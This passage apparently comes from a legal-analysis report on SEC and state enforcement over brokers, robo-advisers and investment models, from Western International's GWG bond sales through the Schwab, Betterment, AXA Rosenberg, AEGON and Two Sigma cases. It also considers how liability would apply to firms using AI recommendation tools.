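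Software could easily have flagged some of what Western's supervisors missed, such as a customer whose net worth quadrupled in three months, or a purchase that the broker called a small part of a retirement account when it was half. But a tool that relied on Barouti's questionnaires would have classified ten ordinary customers as experienced investors. Only someone who talked to those customers could have known that this was wrong, and the person who talked to them had also filled in the forms.

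Written explanations would become weaker evidence if brokers used generative AI to write them. The SEC used the vague reasons on Western's forms to argue that the brokers had no proper basis for their recommendations. An AI tool could write a detailed reason for every sale, compare alternatives, and refer to the customer's goals, even if the broker had considered none of it. Investigators would have to question the broker or check how long the broker had spent on the recommendation. A log showing that a broker approved a two-page analysis in 20 seconds would be better evidence of rubber-stamping than anything on Western's forms.

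The broker's commission would create the same conflict as before, and the tool could add others. If the firm set the tool to favor bonds that paid the firm more, the conflict of interest obligation would clearly apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if issuers secretly paid the vendor to rank their bonds higher. The rule defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a broker or firm, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that isn't disinterested. Following a biased tool arguably fits that definition, but the firm could deal with the conflict only if it knew to ask how the vendor made its money.

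The vendor would be outside this rule, as it is outside FINRA's. The company that wrote Western's due-diligence report was not a defendant either.

The equivalent of that missing report would be the tool's test results and known weaknesses. If the firm's technical staff knew that the tool underestimated the risk of unrated bonds and never told the brokers, the firm would be in much the same position as Western. The brokers would have a better defense than Western's brokers did, because no public prospectus would have warned them about the tool. But that defense would cover only the tool's hidden error, not the risks that GWG had disclosed, since the brokers could still have read that the bonds were speculative and hard to sell.

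### Criticisms of the rule and the cases

Customers cannot sue for a breach of the rule itself. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that it did not believe the rule created any new private right of action and did not intend it to. Customers in arbitration can still claim negligence and cite the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done. But an arbitrator does not have to treat a breach as enough to win, and the retiree would still have to show that the breach caused the loss.

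A lawyer suing firms over GWG bonds called the 2025 sanctions "a slap on the wrist", according to *Tony Barouti and Emerson Equity Case*, a marketing page for investors' lawyers. The lawyer has an interest in saying so, but Western's penalty gives the complaint some support. Western had to pay about $196,000, only slightly more than the $187,000 it received from selling the bonds. A firm that put its chance of being caught at one in five would expect to pay about $39,000, so selling the bonds would still look profitable. Legal costs and a damaged reputation would reduce that profit, perhaps by a lot, since Western spent two years in court.

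Other sellers paid more. Maloney Securities, a Missouri firm, and three of its advisers settled with the SEC over L Bond sales for $437,900, including a $250,000 penalty for the firm, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC claims Missouri B-D, advisors, violated Reg BI in GWG bond sales* (2024). States can also act. The Texas State Securities Board's *Texas Deputy Securities Commissioner Orders Refund and Sanctions Firm and its Agents* (2026) announced orders against Landolt Securities and two individuals for failures in supervising L Bond sales. The orders imposed fines and required refunds for certain clients.

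Some defense lawyers think the SEC asked for too much. Carlton Fields' *Takeaways for Broker-Dealers After SEC's Reg BI Action* argues that Western's brokers should have kept their commissions unless the SEC showed that the bonds were wrong for the customers. The agency had alleged only that the brokers lacked a reasonable basis for thinking the bonds were right, and the customers might have bought them anyway. But brokers are not allowed to recommend a bond they don't understand, so it is hard to see why they should keep a commission earned that way.

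Carlton Fields also objects that the rule does not require firms to share due-diligence reports with brokers, and that the SEC judged the sales in hindsight. The first point is correct, though a firm that withholds the report needs some other way to make sure its brokers understand the product. The hindsight objection is weaker, because GWG had published the main warnings before the sales.

A more basic complaint is that the rule never defines "best interest". The SEC declined to add a definition because what is best depends on the customer and the circumstances, and it noted that the fiduciary duty of investment advisers has no such definition either. Western and its brokers argued that the rule was too vague to give them fair notice of what it required. The SEC asked the court to strike those defenses and lost, according to The Texas Lawbook, but the case settled before the court decided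 whether the rule was too vague.

The rule's vagueness probably made little difference to brokers who did not know what business GWG was in. Ropes & Gray thought that a regulator might have brought a similar case under the older suitability standard. The vagueness could matter much more to a careful broker with an AI tool. If the tool has a good record and the broker spends ten minutes checking each pick, the broker can't tell from the rule whether that is enough. But a detailed definition written in 2019 would probably have included nothing useful about generative AI.

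The last criticism is that the SEC punished the people with the least control. Perkins Coie's *SEC's First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position on Individual Liability* (2022) calls the decision to sue the five brokers aggressive. The brokers appeared to have followed Western's procedures for learning about the bonds, supervisors had approved the sales, and Western knew about GWG's new business but had not told many of its brokers. On this account, the brokers look like moral crumple zones in Elish's sense.

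The comparison only partly works. The brokers were not junior staff. The youngest was 46, and three had been with Western for more than a decade. They kept most of the commission, and there is no sign that they had to decide in a hurry. The SEC also sued the firm and made it pay a penalty almost 13 times as large as each broker's.

But the SEC did not sue the compliance officer who had the report or the supervisors who signed the forms. The rule's structure helps explain why. Its care obligation applies to people who make recommendations, and its compliance obligation applies to the firm, so a manager who designs bad procedures does not personally breach either. With an AI tool, that manager might be the person who chose the software and allowed brokers three minutes to check each pick. To hold that person accountable, regulators would need a different rule, such as the supervision requirements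 that Texas enforced against the two people at Landolt.

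## Enforcement against robo-advisers and the advisers who resell them

Regulation Best Interest puts a duty on each broker who recommends an investment, but a robo-adviser may have no such person. If the retiree had answered an online questionnaire and let software invest the whole $200,000, no individual would have recommended anything, so the retiree would have to hold the firm running the software accountable. Robo-advisers are typically registered investment advisers, so that firm would owe the retiree the same fiduciary duty that a human adviser owes.

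### Fiduciary duty without a human adviser

In an April 2016 policy statement, reprinted by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the Massachusetts Securities Division, a state regulator, said that fully automated robo-advisers "may be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries". It said they typically relied on a short questionnaire, did not check the answers, and did not ask about money held elsewhere. They also could not tell whether a user was a child or someone with failing mental capacity.

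The Division also objected to terms in robo-advisers' contracts. One popular firm made clients responsible for deciding whether the investments were in their own best interests. Many firms required clients to cover the firm for any account losses. The Division accepted that a contract can narrow what an adviser does, but not that it can remove the core of the fiduciary relationship.

Morgan Lewis defended robo-advisers in a white paper that October. It argued that the standard of care depends on the services the client has agreed to buy, so a firm hired to manage one account can meet that standard without providing a full financial plan. Human advisers limit their services in the same way.

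Suppose the retiree will need $50,000 next year for medical treatment, and the questionnaire never asks about upcoming expenses. Under Morgan Lewis's argument, the firm could defend itself by showing that it had clearly agreed to manage the account without considering such expenses. Massachusetts would probably answer that nobody can choose suitable investments without knowing when the client needs the money. The Massachusetts view seems stronger on this point, because the missing fact affects the one service the retiree bought. But this is a reason to improve the questionnaire, since software can collect this information as easily as a person can.

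The policy applied only to advisers that register with the state, so it did not cover the large robo-advisers, which register with the SEC.

SEC staff issued guidance in February 2017. They treated robo-advisers as ordinary advisers with some unusual practical problems, and offered suggestions instead of new rules.

A client may never speak to anyone at the firm, so its website and emails may be all the client has to go on. Staff suggested that firms disclose that an algorithm manages the account, explain its assumptions and limits, and describe when people would override it. Staff also said firms should consider explaining how closely people watch individual accounts. If an outside company helped develop the algorithm, staff said the firm should consider disclosing any conflict this creates, which means the firm has to ask how that company makes money. Staff gave the example of a developer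 that offers the algorithm at a discount because the algorithm steers clients into products that pay the developer a fee.

The staff also noted that some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain an answer, and that the firm might have nobody who could follow up. They suggested that software flag contradictory answers. If the retiree says that losing money would be a disaster but also asks for the fastest possible growth, the software could point this out or send the answers to a person for review. Many robo-advisers let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, and the staff suggested warning clients whose choice did not match their stated goals.

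Every SEC-registered adviser must have written compliance policies and a chief compliance officer. For a robo-adviser, SEC staff suggested that these policies cover testing the code before and after launch, checking that it works as the firm has described it to clients, overseeing outside developers, and telling clients about code changes that may materially affect their portfolios.

### Wealthfront and Hedgeable

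The SEC (2018) announced its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion and offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's taxes. The client loses the tax benefit for that year if they buy the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale.

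*In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (SEC, 2018) found that Wealthfront's claim to monitor client accounts for wash sales was false from October 2012 until mid-May 2016. Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do that monitoring. At least 31 percent of the accounts in its tax-loss harvesting program had some wash sales, for instance when the software rebalanced a portfolio or the client ordered a trade.

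Wealthfront was at fault for describing its software inaccurately, since the same software with an accurate description would not have misled anyone. The harm was small for most clients. Wash sales amounted to about 2.3 percent of the losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. A client with $10,000 in harvested losses and a 25 percent tax rate would, on average, have had about $58 of tax savings delayed. *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (InvestmentNews, 2018) reports that Wealthfront made a similar point about the average client in its reply.

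The other firm, Hedgeable, managed about $81 million and faced enforcement action over its advertising. It compared its clients' returns with a "Robo-Index" it had made up to represent two competitors. The comparison showed Hedgeable's clients gaining 4.2 percent a year over 2014 and 2015 while the competitors' clients lost 0.53 percent.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) describes how the firm got these numbers. Hedgeable counted only 22 client accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Its method favored clients who had stayed for a full calendar year, who were likely to have done better than those who left. It lacked its competitors' actual results, so it estimated them from the competitors' websites and got some of the weights wrong. It also presented two-year returns as annual ones, which roughly doubled its clients' apparent gain. The chief compliance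 officer did not know that the firm's social media posts counted as marketing, and so did not review them.

The algorithm did not cause any of these problems. A human adviser could have published the same misleading comparison, and the SEC applied the same advertising rules that it applies to human advisers.

Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty and Hedgeable paid $80,000. Both penalties went to the US Treasury, so clients received no money from the orders. But Wealthfront had to send every client a copy of its order, from which they could have learned that they might have a claim.

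### Schwab's cash allocations

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios was a robo-adviser that Charles Schwab advertised as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Its portfolios held between 6 and 29.4 percent of clients' money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Suppose the retiree's $200,000 portfolio held 20 percent in cash, or $40,000. If the bank earned 2.5 percent on that money and paid the retiree 0.5 percent, it would make $800 a year. That equals a 0.4 percent advisory fee on the whole portfolio, but the retiree would never see a charge.

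Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

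Schwab set the cash level for business reasons but presented it as the algorithm's decision. Testing the code would probably not have exposed this, because software can correctly build a portfolio around a cash level that someone set in advance for other reasons. An investigator would have to ask who chose that level and why.

The SEC charged three Schwab subsidiaries over their disclosures between March 2015 and November 2018 and over their compliance policies. It did not charge Schwab with choosing an unreasonable amount of cash, and holding some cash is not wrong in itself. In June 2022, the subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of about $52 million in surrendered profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC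 Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) emphasized that the company had neither admitted nor denied the allegations and had addressed the matters years earlier.

### The class action against Schwab

Three clients had also sued in September 2021 to recover money for themselves and other clients, claiming that the cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2022 (InvestmentNews, *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser*, 2022), days before the SEC announced its settlement.

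The judge did not decide whether Schwab had treated its clients properly. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most large class actions that use state law to allege deception in connection with trading nationally listed securities. The clients had brought state-law claims, some of which did not require proof that Schwab had misled anyone. They argued that any deception was immaterial to a decision to buy or sell a listed security.

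The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023). The accounts could hold only cash or listed investments, so objecting to too much cash also meant objecting to how Schwab traded the listed investments. The court also held that the claims were essentially about deception, since the clients described the cash as an undeclared fee. It did not let them amend the complaint, because no change would have saved it. The ruling is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later courts.

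The 1998 law restricts only class actions, so a client could still bring an individual claim. But few people would pay a lawyer to recover a loss of $800 a year. Federal remedies are also limited. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can ask a court to void a contract that violates the Investment Advisers Act and get back what they paid under it, but cannot sue for damages under the act. Schwab charged no advisory fee, so its clients would have had little to get back.

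Schwab's clients therefore depended on the SEC for compensation. The $187 million was a little over a third of the plaintiffs' highest estimate of the loss, but the two numbers measure different things, and the plaintiffs stood to gain from a high estimate.

### Betterment's coding errors and the adviser who noticed

The Betterment case is the only one of the four in which the software malfunctioned. Like Wealthfront, Betterment offered tax-loss harvesting. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) covers several problems that together cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

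Betterment originally scanned every account for losses each trading day. In January 2016 it made a business decision to scan every other day because of limits on how much client trading it could handle. The firm did not analyze how the change would affect clients or tell them about it, and it continued to promise daily scans in some of its marketing until 2019. About 25,000 clients lost $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or about $76 each on average.

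Another problem affected clients who combined a Betterment portfolio with one from an outside manager. Both portfolios might hold the same fund, so selling it at a loss in one and buying it in the other could trigger a wash sale. To avoid this, Betterment's engineers stopped the software from harvesting some of those losses. The precaution was sensible, but the firm did not tell clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in total, or roughly $310 each.

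The actual malfunctions were two coding errors that left harvesting off for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on. One occurred because two databases did not exchange data properly, and lasted almost three years. The other affected joint trust accounts. The errors affected far fewer accounts than the scanning change, but at least 700 accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million, or roughly $1,570 each.

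Betterment learned of both errors from outsiders rather than through its own testing. A client asked about the trust account error in June 2018. Betterment learned of the database error in January 2019, when an outside investment adviser who had put clients on its platform asked about how little harvesting their accounts showed. The adviser caught a serious fault without seeing any code, by comparing what the software had done with what it was supposed to do.

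After the inquiry, Betterment credited the accounts of that adviser's clients with about $9,000, but it did not compensate other clients who had lost tax savings by combining portfolios. For the database error, it gave certain clients about $28,600 for 2018 and nothing for the earlier years. Betterment told them by email that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018, although it knew that the error had lasted much longer.

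In July 2018, a month after learning of the trust account error, Betterment added a contract clause disclaiming liability for failing to harvest a particular loss, and did not notify existing clients. The SEC found that changing the contract without notice violated the firm's fiduciary duty, but did not say that the error prompted the clause.

Some of these problems lasted because the people who wrote the disclosures did not talk enough with those who changed the software. In July 2017 Betterment adopted a policy requiring compliance staff to check whether software changes made disclosures inaccurate, but the daily-scan claims stayed up for almost two more years. The firm did not adopt procedures that reliably brought engineers and compliance staff together until April 2021. Western International Securities had a similar problem with the L Bond report that its brokers never saw.

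Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, which the SEC set aside for affected clients. That is more than twice what they had lost.

### Why only firms were charged

The SEC did not charge any individual in these four cases. No broker or adviser presented the recommendations, so there was no obvious person to blame, which at least avoided the problem of moral crumple zones. Each company also dealt with its clients directly, so it could not easily argue that somebody else was responsible for what the clients were told.

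The law also made the SEC's cases against the firms easier. The main antifraud provision it used against Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Betterment covers negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive clients. Betterment would not have been helped by proving that its engineers and compliance staff had all acted in good faith.

Charging only the firm seems reasonable for Betterment, because the engineers may not have known what the website promised and the marketing staff may not have known that the scans had changed. It is harder to justify for Schwab, where some people at the company set the cash levels and others approved the description of them. The $135 million penalty falls on the company and ultimately its shareholders, while the people who made those choices may lose nothing. The SEC can also sanction individuals, as it did years earlier in the AXA Rosenberg case,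 when it sanctioned managers over a faulty investment model.

All four cases also concerned honesty and compliance procedures more than the quality of the advice. The SEC did not find that any of these firms had put clients in unsuitable portfolios. If Schwab had clearly explained that it held extra cash to make money for its bank, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, even though clients would have earned the same returns. These precedents would give little help to a client harmed by a bad algorithm that the firm had described accurately.

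### Advisers who resell a robo-adviser

Many investors reach a robo-adviser through a human adviser, as did the clients of the adviser who asked Betterment questions. In July 2016, Massachusetts issued a policy on these arrangements, which covered about 700 state-registered advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor (2016). William Galvin, the state's top securities regulator, said it would be "a positive step" if a human adviser provided services that the robo-adviser did not.

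The policy requires advisers to show that they do this. They must name the robo-adviser, explain that it uses algorithms, and tell clients if they could hire it directly without paying the adviser. They must also explain what they add for their own fee, such as setting financial goals or regularly reviewing the client's whole portfolio. If they cannot change the investments the robo-adviser picks, they must say so. The Division will not accept boilerplate descriptions, even if a compliance consultant wrote them.

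Suppose a robo-adviser charges the retiree 0.25 percent, or $500 a year, and a human adviser charges another 1 percent, or $2,000, for setting up the account. The adviser would have to tell the retiree that the same portfolio was available for $500. The Division could then compare the adviser's $2,000 with what other advisers charged for similar arrangements and decide whether it was excessive. An adviser who did nothing after the account was open would have trouble justifying the fee.

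This is a useful test for rubber-stamping, because an adviser who merely passes on the software's decisions has little to list. It also makes the adviser responsible for at least one judgment about the software, namely whether it offers investments that suit the client. If it does not, the adviser must tell the client and act accordingly. Many robo-advisers mainly use exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares), and some clients need something else.

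But the policy deals mainly with disclosure and fees, and does not explain who should pay if the robo-adviser makes a mistake that the human adviser could have caught. Under Massachusetts's approach, an adviser who promised "ongoing monitoring" but failed to notice that the robo-adviser had done no tax-loss harvesting for three years would have difficulty defending themselves, since the promise would be in writing. An adviser who promised only to help with the initial questionnaire would have a better defense. This gives cautious advisers a reason to promise less, although they would then have to justify their fees with fewer services.

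The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Policy Statements* page still lists both of the 2016 policies.

### Vanguard and Empower

A person who introduces clients to a managed portfolio can also create a conflict of interest that the portfolio itself does not have. In August 2025, the SEC brought two cases about the conflicts that can arise when a firm pays staff to persuade people to hand over their accounts. Neither case depended on how the portfolios chose their investments.

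Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services manages clients' portfolios for a fee. From August 2020 to December 2023, the company judged the service's advisers partly on how many clients they enrolled and how many stayed, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC orders Vanguard, Empower to pay more than $25M*. These results affected the advisers' bonuses, raises and, at times, promotions. Yet Vanguard had claimed its advisers had "no financial incentives", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The SEC found that the firm's disclosures contradicted each other.

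Vanguard agreed to pay $19.5 million into a fund for clients. The case against Empower concerned its staff's advice to people in government workplace retirement plans on whether to enroll in a fee-based managed account. Two Empower companies agreed to pay about $6 million. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported slightly more than that, and 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Fines Vanguard, Empower for Failure to Adequately Disclose* reported slightly less.

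Suppose a Vanguard adviser had told the retiree that enrolling was a good idea and that the adviser had nothing to gain from it. The retiree would have had less reason to ask whether the service was worth its fee. Even if the portfolio had been excellent, the retiree would have decided based on false information. In Schwab's case the conflict was in the portfolio, whereas here it was in the adviser's pay. A firm could have both problems, and fixing the software would solve only the first.

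Both actions were against companies, not the advisers who had recommended enrollment. Leaving the advisers out seems fairer here than it would have been in the L Bond cases, because they had not designed the pay system or written the disclosures, and the SEC's complaint was that the two did not match. That reasoning would not apply to an adviser who knew about the bonus and personally denied it to a client.

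The remedy was again disclosure. Advisers can generally keep a conflict of interest if they explain it well enough for the client to give informed consent, so Vanguard could have kept rewarding enrollment if it had clearly disclosed the practice. But a client who reads that the adviser may earn a bonus cannot easily tell from the document how much the bonus influenced the advice.

### What examiners check

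Most advisers' use of AI will never lead to an enforcement case, so routine examinations matter more for everyday practice. SEC examiners reported in November 2021 that nearly every robo-adviser they had examined fell short in some way, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023). The staff had issued its voluntary guidance almost five years earlier, which suggests that guidance alone had not been enough.

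The SEC has not replaced advisers' existing duties with a rule written for AI. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so examiners apply those duties. Their priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 included checking whether firms described their automated tools accurately and whether the firms' controls matched those descriptions. Those checks could have caught the problems at Wealthfront and Betterment.

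The examiners also planned to check whether algorithms gave advice that fit each investor's profile, including for older investors. This check goes further than the four robo-adviser orders, because an honest description would not excuse advice that was wrong for the client. Examiners would need records of what the client told the firm and what the software recommended. If a human adviser passed on the recommendation, they would also need to know what the adviser changed and why. Betterment could not even produce accurate records of which clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017.

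## Investment models with known faults: AXA Rosenberg, AEGON and Two Sigma

In the robo-adviser cases, the SEC mostly objected to what firms had told clients about their software, and it charged no individuals. In three other cases, people at a firm knew of a weakness in an investment model, or had good reason to suspect one, while the firm kept using it to invest clients' money. Each led to charges against at least one person. The models were sets of mathematical rules, written into software, for choosing investments or setting how much to put into each.

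### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions. One of its companies, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, built an investment model that its sister companies used to run clients' portfolios with little human involvement. One part of the model valued companies, another estimated risks, and a third, the optimizer, balanced the valuations against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

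In April 2007 the research center introduced a new version of the risk part, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains that some risk figures were in percentages and others in decimals, and that the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5 percent could therefore reach the optimizer as 0.05 instead of 5. As a result, the optimizer gave too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as those that come from being in the same industry. The center's simulations before the launch did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independent checked the programmers' work.

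An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with a planned replacement, and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model, decided the fix should wait for the replacement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he also told the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet, and specifically not to tell the global chief investment officer.

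Clients were already complaining that their portfolios were too concentrated in some industries, so a team in London was testing the model. In September, some of the research center's employees admitted the error to that team. Later that month the investment committee approved the correction for US portfolios, although some of its members did not know there was an error. In October a director asked the board about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned the truth in late November, when an employee came forward. The firm told the SEC on March 31, 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later.

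The error cost 608 portfolios about $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay all of it and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg, who had owned or controlled 21 percent of the firm, separately agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty and to be barred from the industry. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The error had gone unnoticed for 26 months when the employee found it, and Rosenberg's decision left it in place for another three or four months. The firm therefore repaid losses from a long period when nobody there knew about the error, while Rosenberg was punished for what he did after he learned of it. The SEC's enforcement director said that Rosenberg "chose concealment over candor", according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. The SEC did not charge the two programmers.

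The SEC also took no action against a senior executive who had played a limited role in the concealment but had argued for telling the chief executive. That argument probably would not have protected him on its own, because the SEC (2012) gave several other reasons for its decision, including that he was the first to offer his cooperation and had since retired from the industry.

### AEGON's unchecked models

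In 2010 AEGON USA Investment Management asked a junior analyst to build models for managing investments. He had recently finished an MBA, had never managed a portfolio and had no formal training in financial modeling. AEGON and three affiliated Transamerica companies later sold 15 funds and insurance portfolios based on his models, along with similar strategies for individual accounts. They advertised some of these as "emotionless" and "model-driven".

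AEGON received two warnings in the fall of 2011, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018). Internal auditors found that the firm had no formal controls to ensure that its models worked, which managers estimated they could fix by the end of March 2012. An employee in the risk department also objected by email to launching a new fund, the Tactical Income Fund, before anyone had validated its model by checking its logic, formulas and results.

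AEGON launched the fund anyway. Within three days, a quick review found that the model's allocations did not add up to 100 percent. The firm corrected the errors this review found but did not examine the model again until the summer of 2013. It eventually found more than 50 errors across its models. In some cases, the analyst had entered a plain number instead of a percentage, such as 1.77 instead of 1.77 percent, much the same mistake as AXA Rosenberg's.

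In September 2013 AEGON stopped using the income fund's model, but it did not tell investors or the fund's board. The prospectus first mentioned a model the following March, when it said that the managers "may" use one. This vague wording concealed the fact that they had stopped using the fund's original model six months earlier, which investors would have wanted to know.

The firm had also misled investors about who was in charge. Prospectuses named an experienced senior manager as the only portfolio manager of several funds that the analyst ran day to day. When someone asked the senior manager to approve a description of how some of these portfolios invested, he forwarded the request to a colleague and wrote "Help." He objected when he learned that he was the named manager of the income fund, but the firm kept his name on it. The board had approved the fund partly because it was comfortable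 with his involvement. The analyst said in a podcast that he had no power to override the model, so neither man was exercising the human judgment the board relied on.

The four companies agreed to pay $97.6 million into a fund for investors. Two former AEGON executives also settled, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018). Bradley Beman, the global chief investment officer, paid $65,000 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the mutual funds' models worked and for contributing to the firm's compliance failures. Kevin Giles, the director of new initiatives, paid $25,000 for contributing to those compliance failures. The Hedge Fund Law Report describes the allegation against both men as negligence. The SEC announced no charges against the analyst, whom AEGON had dismissed in August 2013.

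### The firm that passed the models on

Transamerica Financial Advisors, one of the four companies, had representatives who offered AEGON's strategies to clients, but it did not build or run the models. It was therefore in nearly the same position as a broker-dealer whose brokers pass on a tool's picks.

Before the company chose AEGON, its employees discussed the analyst by email and wrote that "we take the hit if he screws it up". They never told clients about this risk. In May 2014 AEGON told the company to stop describing the strategies as using "a quantitative econometric model" and to refer instead to "qualitative and quantitative factors". The company did not ask why, and learned about the errors only in August.

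It made a similar mistake with strategies from F-Squared, an unrelated firm that advertised returns since April 2001. When the company asked for corrected figures, F-Squared replied that it had the necessary data only from January 2003. The company took no action, although the reply meant that F-Squared could not support almost two years of its advertised record.

Transamerica Financial Advisors paid about $2.8 million over both sets of strategies, compared with AEGON's $49.3 million. Although it knew of no particular error in AEGON's models when it sold them, it was liable because it had reason to check them and did not. The SEC did not charge the representatives who had presented the strategies to clients. If the retiree's broker-dealer had similar doubts about its AI tool and never followed them up, the same reasoning could make the firm liable for what it told customers about the tool,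 though not necessarily for the $60,000 loss.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

By March 2019, employees of Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, had recognized weaknesses in some of its models, but the firm failed to address them reasonably, according to the SEC (2025). Employees had access that let them make unauthorized changes to models used to invest clients' money.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that one of them, Jian Wu, manipulated models to increase his own pay. He received about $23 million for 2022 and admitted to making unapproved changes in August 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025). After Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the models again to hide what he had done, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel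 SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

The SEC settled with Two Sigma's two advisory firms in January 2025, eight months before anyone charged Wu. The firms agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. Two Sigma had known for years about the weaknesses in its models, so it could not simply blame a dishonest employee.

The SEC also penalized Two Sigma for making departing employees state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Such a requirement can discourage the people most likely to know about a fault from reporting it. AXA Rosenberg's chief executive learned of the coding error only because an employee spoke up.

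In September 2025 the SEC sued Wu, and federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. He had reportedly returned to China in 2023, so a US court may never test the allegations.

### What made individuals liable

The SEC did not punish anyone in these cases for an honest mistake in a model. Rosenberg's offense was hiding a fault in a model he had designed. Beman and Giles were penalized for failures in how AEGON developed and checked its models. The charges against Wu concern changes he allegedly made on purpose. Hiding a fault also drew a far larger penalty than failing to look for one, since Rosenberg's was 38 times Beman's and came with a bar. But the cases involve only four people and none went to trial, so they are weak evidence of a general rule.

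If managers were liable only for faults they knew about, they would have a reason not to test their models. The SEC avoided this in the AEGON case by relying partly on its rule that advisers must have written compliance policies. The rule does not mention models, but the SEC reasoned, as it had against AXA Rosenberg's research center, that a firm misleads clients if it says its model controls risk and the model does not. The firm therefore needs procedures to make sure the model works as described. Garver and Frumkin (2018) drew the same lesson for other firms from the AEGON case in *Recent Enforcement Provides Guidance on Internal Controls and Disclosure for Quant Managers*.

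Through settlements, the SEC has thus built up a legal expectation that firms validate their models. This expectation depends on what a firm has told its clients. A firm that promised less might have less to validate, but it would still owe its clients a fiduciary duty of care.

In *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, Pittman (2017) argues that this approach misunderstands models. Pittman is a former SEC official whose previous law firm had represented AXA Rosenberg. He considers models a form of research that always contains errors. He compares finding a defect to learning any other new fact about an investment, and argues that in most cases a manager should not have to disclose the defect or repay clients. He notes that many in the industry read the AXA Rosenberg orders as making firms liable for programming errors even if they had been careful (strict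 liability).

Pittman has a point about equal treatment, since a human analyst who misreads a company's accounts does not usually have to repay clients, and it is not obvious why a programmer's slip should be different. The repayment of losses from before June 2009 also partly supports the strict liability reading. But AXA Rosenberg had not been careful. Nobody independent had checked the code, and the firm told clients its risk controls were working after employees knew they were not. The comparison with ordinary research is weaker still for AEGON's models, because an affiliate had advertised that a quantitative strategy "limits the potential for human error".

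### When there is no faulty line of code

AXA Rosenberg's code was clearly in error because it failed to convert decimals as its programmers had intended. An AI model that learned from data can run as intended and still give bad answers. For example, the tool that recommended the retiree's bond might underestimate the risk of all unrated bonds because its training data contained few defaults, and engineers could not trace that problem to a line of code.

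People can still know about such a fault. Suppose the firm checks 500 unrated bonds that the tool gave a 2 percent chance of default. About 10 should have defaulted. If 50 did, and there was no recession to explain it, a manager who read the results and told brokers to keep using the tool would be in much the same position as Rosenberg. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error also noticed unexpected results first, then traced them to the code.

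The case is harder when 14 of the bonds default. If defaults were independent, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the manager would have reason to suspect the tool but would not know that it was faulty. Pittman's argument is stronger here, because every statistical model is somewhat wrong and a firm cannot warn clients about every disappointing test. To address this, the firm could decide before testing what result would make it restrict the tool, and record who made that decision. A manager who then ignored a failed test could not easily claim that the evidence was ambiguous.

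Fixing the fault may also take longer with an AI model. AXA Rosenberg could correct its code, but retraining an AI model takes time and can introduce new faults. The firm using the model could still protect customers in the meantime by blocking recommendations of unrated bonds. Two Sigma's failure is easier to avoid with AI, because a firm can restrict and log changes to a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) without understanding what each one does.

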